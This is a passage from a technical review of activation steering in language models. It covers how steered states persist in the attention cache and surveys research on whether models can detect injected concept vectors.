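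Reading its own text can still help a steered model stay coherent. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries at most 17 bits of information, so it leaves out nearly everything else about the activation. Steering therefore affects the text only when it changes which token is chosen, and even then the model can often make the odd word fit. For example, an answer about closets that suddenly mentions saffron can go on to discuss where to keep spices. A judge would call the result coherent, even though no layer had removed the effect of steering.

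Explicit restarts are too rare to explain why steered text is usually readable at moderate strengths. Models could much more often continue the text in a way that makes odd words fit, without an explicit restart, but the experiment doesn't measure this.

### Steered states in the attention cache

Each new token starts from an ordinary embedding, but attention soon brings in the effects of earlier steering. At every layer, attention compares the current position with vectors called keys at earlier positions, and copies in information from vectors called values. The software stores these vectors in a key-value (KV) cache to avoid recomputing them for each token. If an experimenter steers at layer 16, later layers compute their keys and values at every steered position from altered activations. These keys and values stay in the cache after the experimenter turns the steering off.

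*KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) argues that the effects of ordinary steering can build up across layers and tokens. Its method instead changes the cached keys and values once, after the model has read the prompt. The claim about build-up is an argument for this method, not a measurement.

A rough calculation suggests how large the build-up could be. Suppose each layer's attention copies in 5% of the average perturbation at the positions it reads, and spreads its weight evenly. After a 100-token prompt without steering, steered positions make up half of the context once the model has written 100 tokens, and 90% once it has written 900. As that share approaches 100%, each layer multiplies the perturbation by up to 1.05, so 16 layers multiply it by up to

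$$1.05^{16} \approx 2.2 .$$

A strength that is safe for a short answer might therefore be too high for a long one. But the build-up is limited, because attention weights sum to one and the number of layers is fixed. If text keeps getting worse over many thousands of tokens, the text itself is the more likely cause, for example because the model is copying its own repetitions.

Xenos and colleagues measured a decline of this kind in Qwen3 8B over 20-turn conversations, steering every reply and keeping the cache throughout. They counted a reply as usable if it was reasonably fluent and expressed the target concept. With an ordinary mean-difference vector, the share of usable replies fell from 36% at the start to 10% at the end because the model got stuck in repetition loops. With their own method, which removes from the vector whatever varies mainly with other concepts, the share fell only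 from 93% to 80%. With a system prompt instead of steering, it fell from 91% to 71%, mainly because the model drifted away from the concept while staying fluent.

They link the decline to the persistent cache, but the conversation also contained every earlier reply as text. Their general setup always took the most probable token and had no penalty for repetition, which makes loops more likely. The filtered vector also left 20 turns of steered states in the cache, yet most replies stayed usable, so a steered cache doesn't ruin text by itself. The unwanted content in the ordinary vector may cause the damage. One could separate the effects of the cache and the text by recomputing the cache from the same conversation with steering off before each new reply. If the loops continued, the text would be sustaining them.

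The same question applies to the restarts in Llama 3.3 70B. The unsteered copy had no steering at new tokens, and it also had a clean cache. Either difference could explain why its restarts succeeded about twice as often. Turning off the steering at the moment of a restart while keeping the old cache would show how much each matters.

### Can models detect the perturbation itself?

A model that could detect a steering vector directly might correct for it before writing anything odd. Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) reports that Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, devised a test for this ability in 2025. In his method, called concept injection, researchers add a vector for a concept such as "oceans" to a model's activations, then ask the model whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.

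*Introspection or entropy?*, a forum post that re-examines the result from Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), says that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the injected concept in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. Lindsey's paper reports that Opus 4.1 never claimed to detect an injection when there was none, though some other models did. At high strengths, the injected concept took over the response, and the model no longer reported it as an injection.

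Lindsey counts a report as introspective only if the model couldn't have inferred it from its own earlier output. Some reports don't meet that standard. In one trial, Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything, began to talk about amphitheatres, and only then reported an injected thought about amphitheatres. This behavior is much like the restarts in Llama.

*Latent Introspection* (2026) avoids this problem by injecting the concept only into the earlier context. Qwen2.5 Coder 32B never writes a token while the steering is on, so any trace of the concept has to reach its answer through the attention cache. The paper finds that models can detect these earlier injections, so steered states in the cache seem to carry information a model can report.

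A model may also answer "yes" because a perturbation has made it less certain about everything. Suppose "no" normally leads by 5 points of log odds, which gives "yes" a probability of 0.7%. If the perturbation halves that lead, the probability rises to 7.6%, although the model has detected nothing. The injected vector also makes its own concept more likely to come up, so the model may then name the right one. *Introspection or entropy?* tests for this by asking injected models unrelated factual questions and checking whether they answer "yes" more often there too. It concludes that the open models it tested don't meet the full standard for introspection.

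Results from other open models are mixed. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into a Qwen and a Llama model and found that the models often detected that something was wrong but named the wrong concept. The paper's detection rates exclude garbled and off-topic responses, which became more common as the injection got stronger, so the rates cover only models that were still coherent. A separate post, *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B*, reports a failed replication.

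Training can make detection far more reliable. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes work by Rivera and Africa, who fine-tuned models to detect steering with up to 95.5% accuracy and no false alarms, and to name 71.2% of concepts that weren't in the training data. They also found that later layers gradually turn different injected vectors toward a shared direction that signals detection. So at least in these models, the layers pass on evidence of the perturbation instead of just erasing it. These tests measure only whether the models detect a vector, not whether they correct for it.

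The most recent review, Shiller's *LLM Introspection* (2026), is sceptical. Shiller reports repeating the existing experiments on a wide range of models, testing explanations that don't involve introspection, and examining how models' trained habit of denying that they have mental states affects their answers. The results are "fairly messy," and Shiller concludes that other factors can account for much of what looks like introspection in open models. The strongest candidates for introspection are private models that only their developers can test in this way, so Shiller puts the burden on those developers to show that their models are different.
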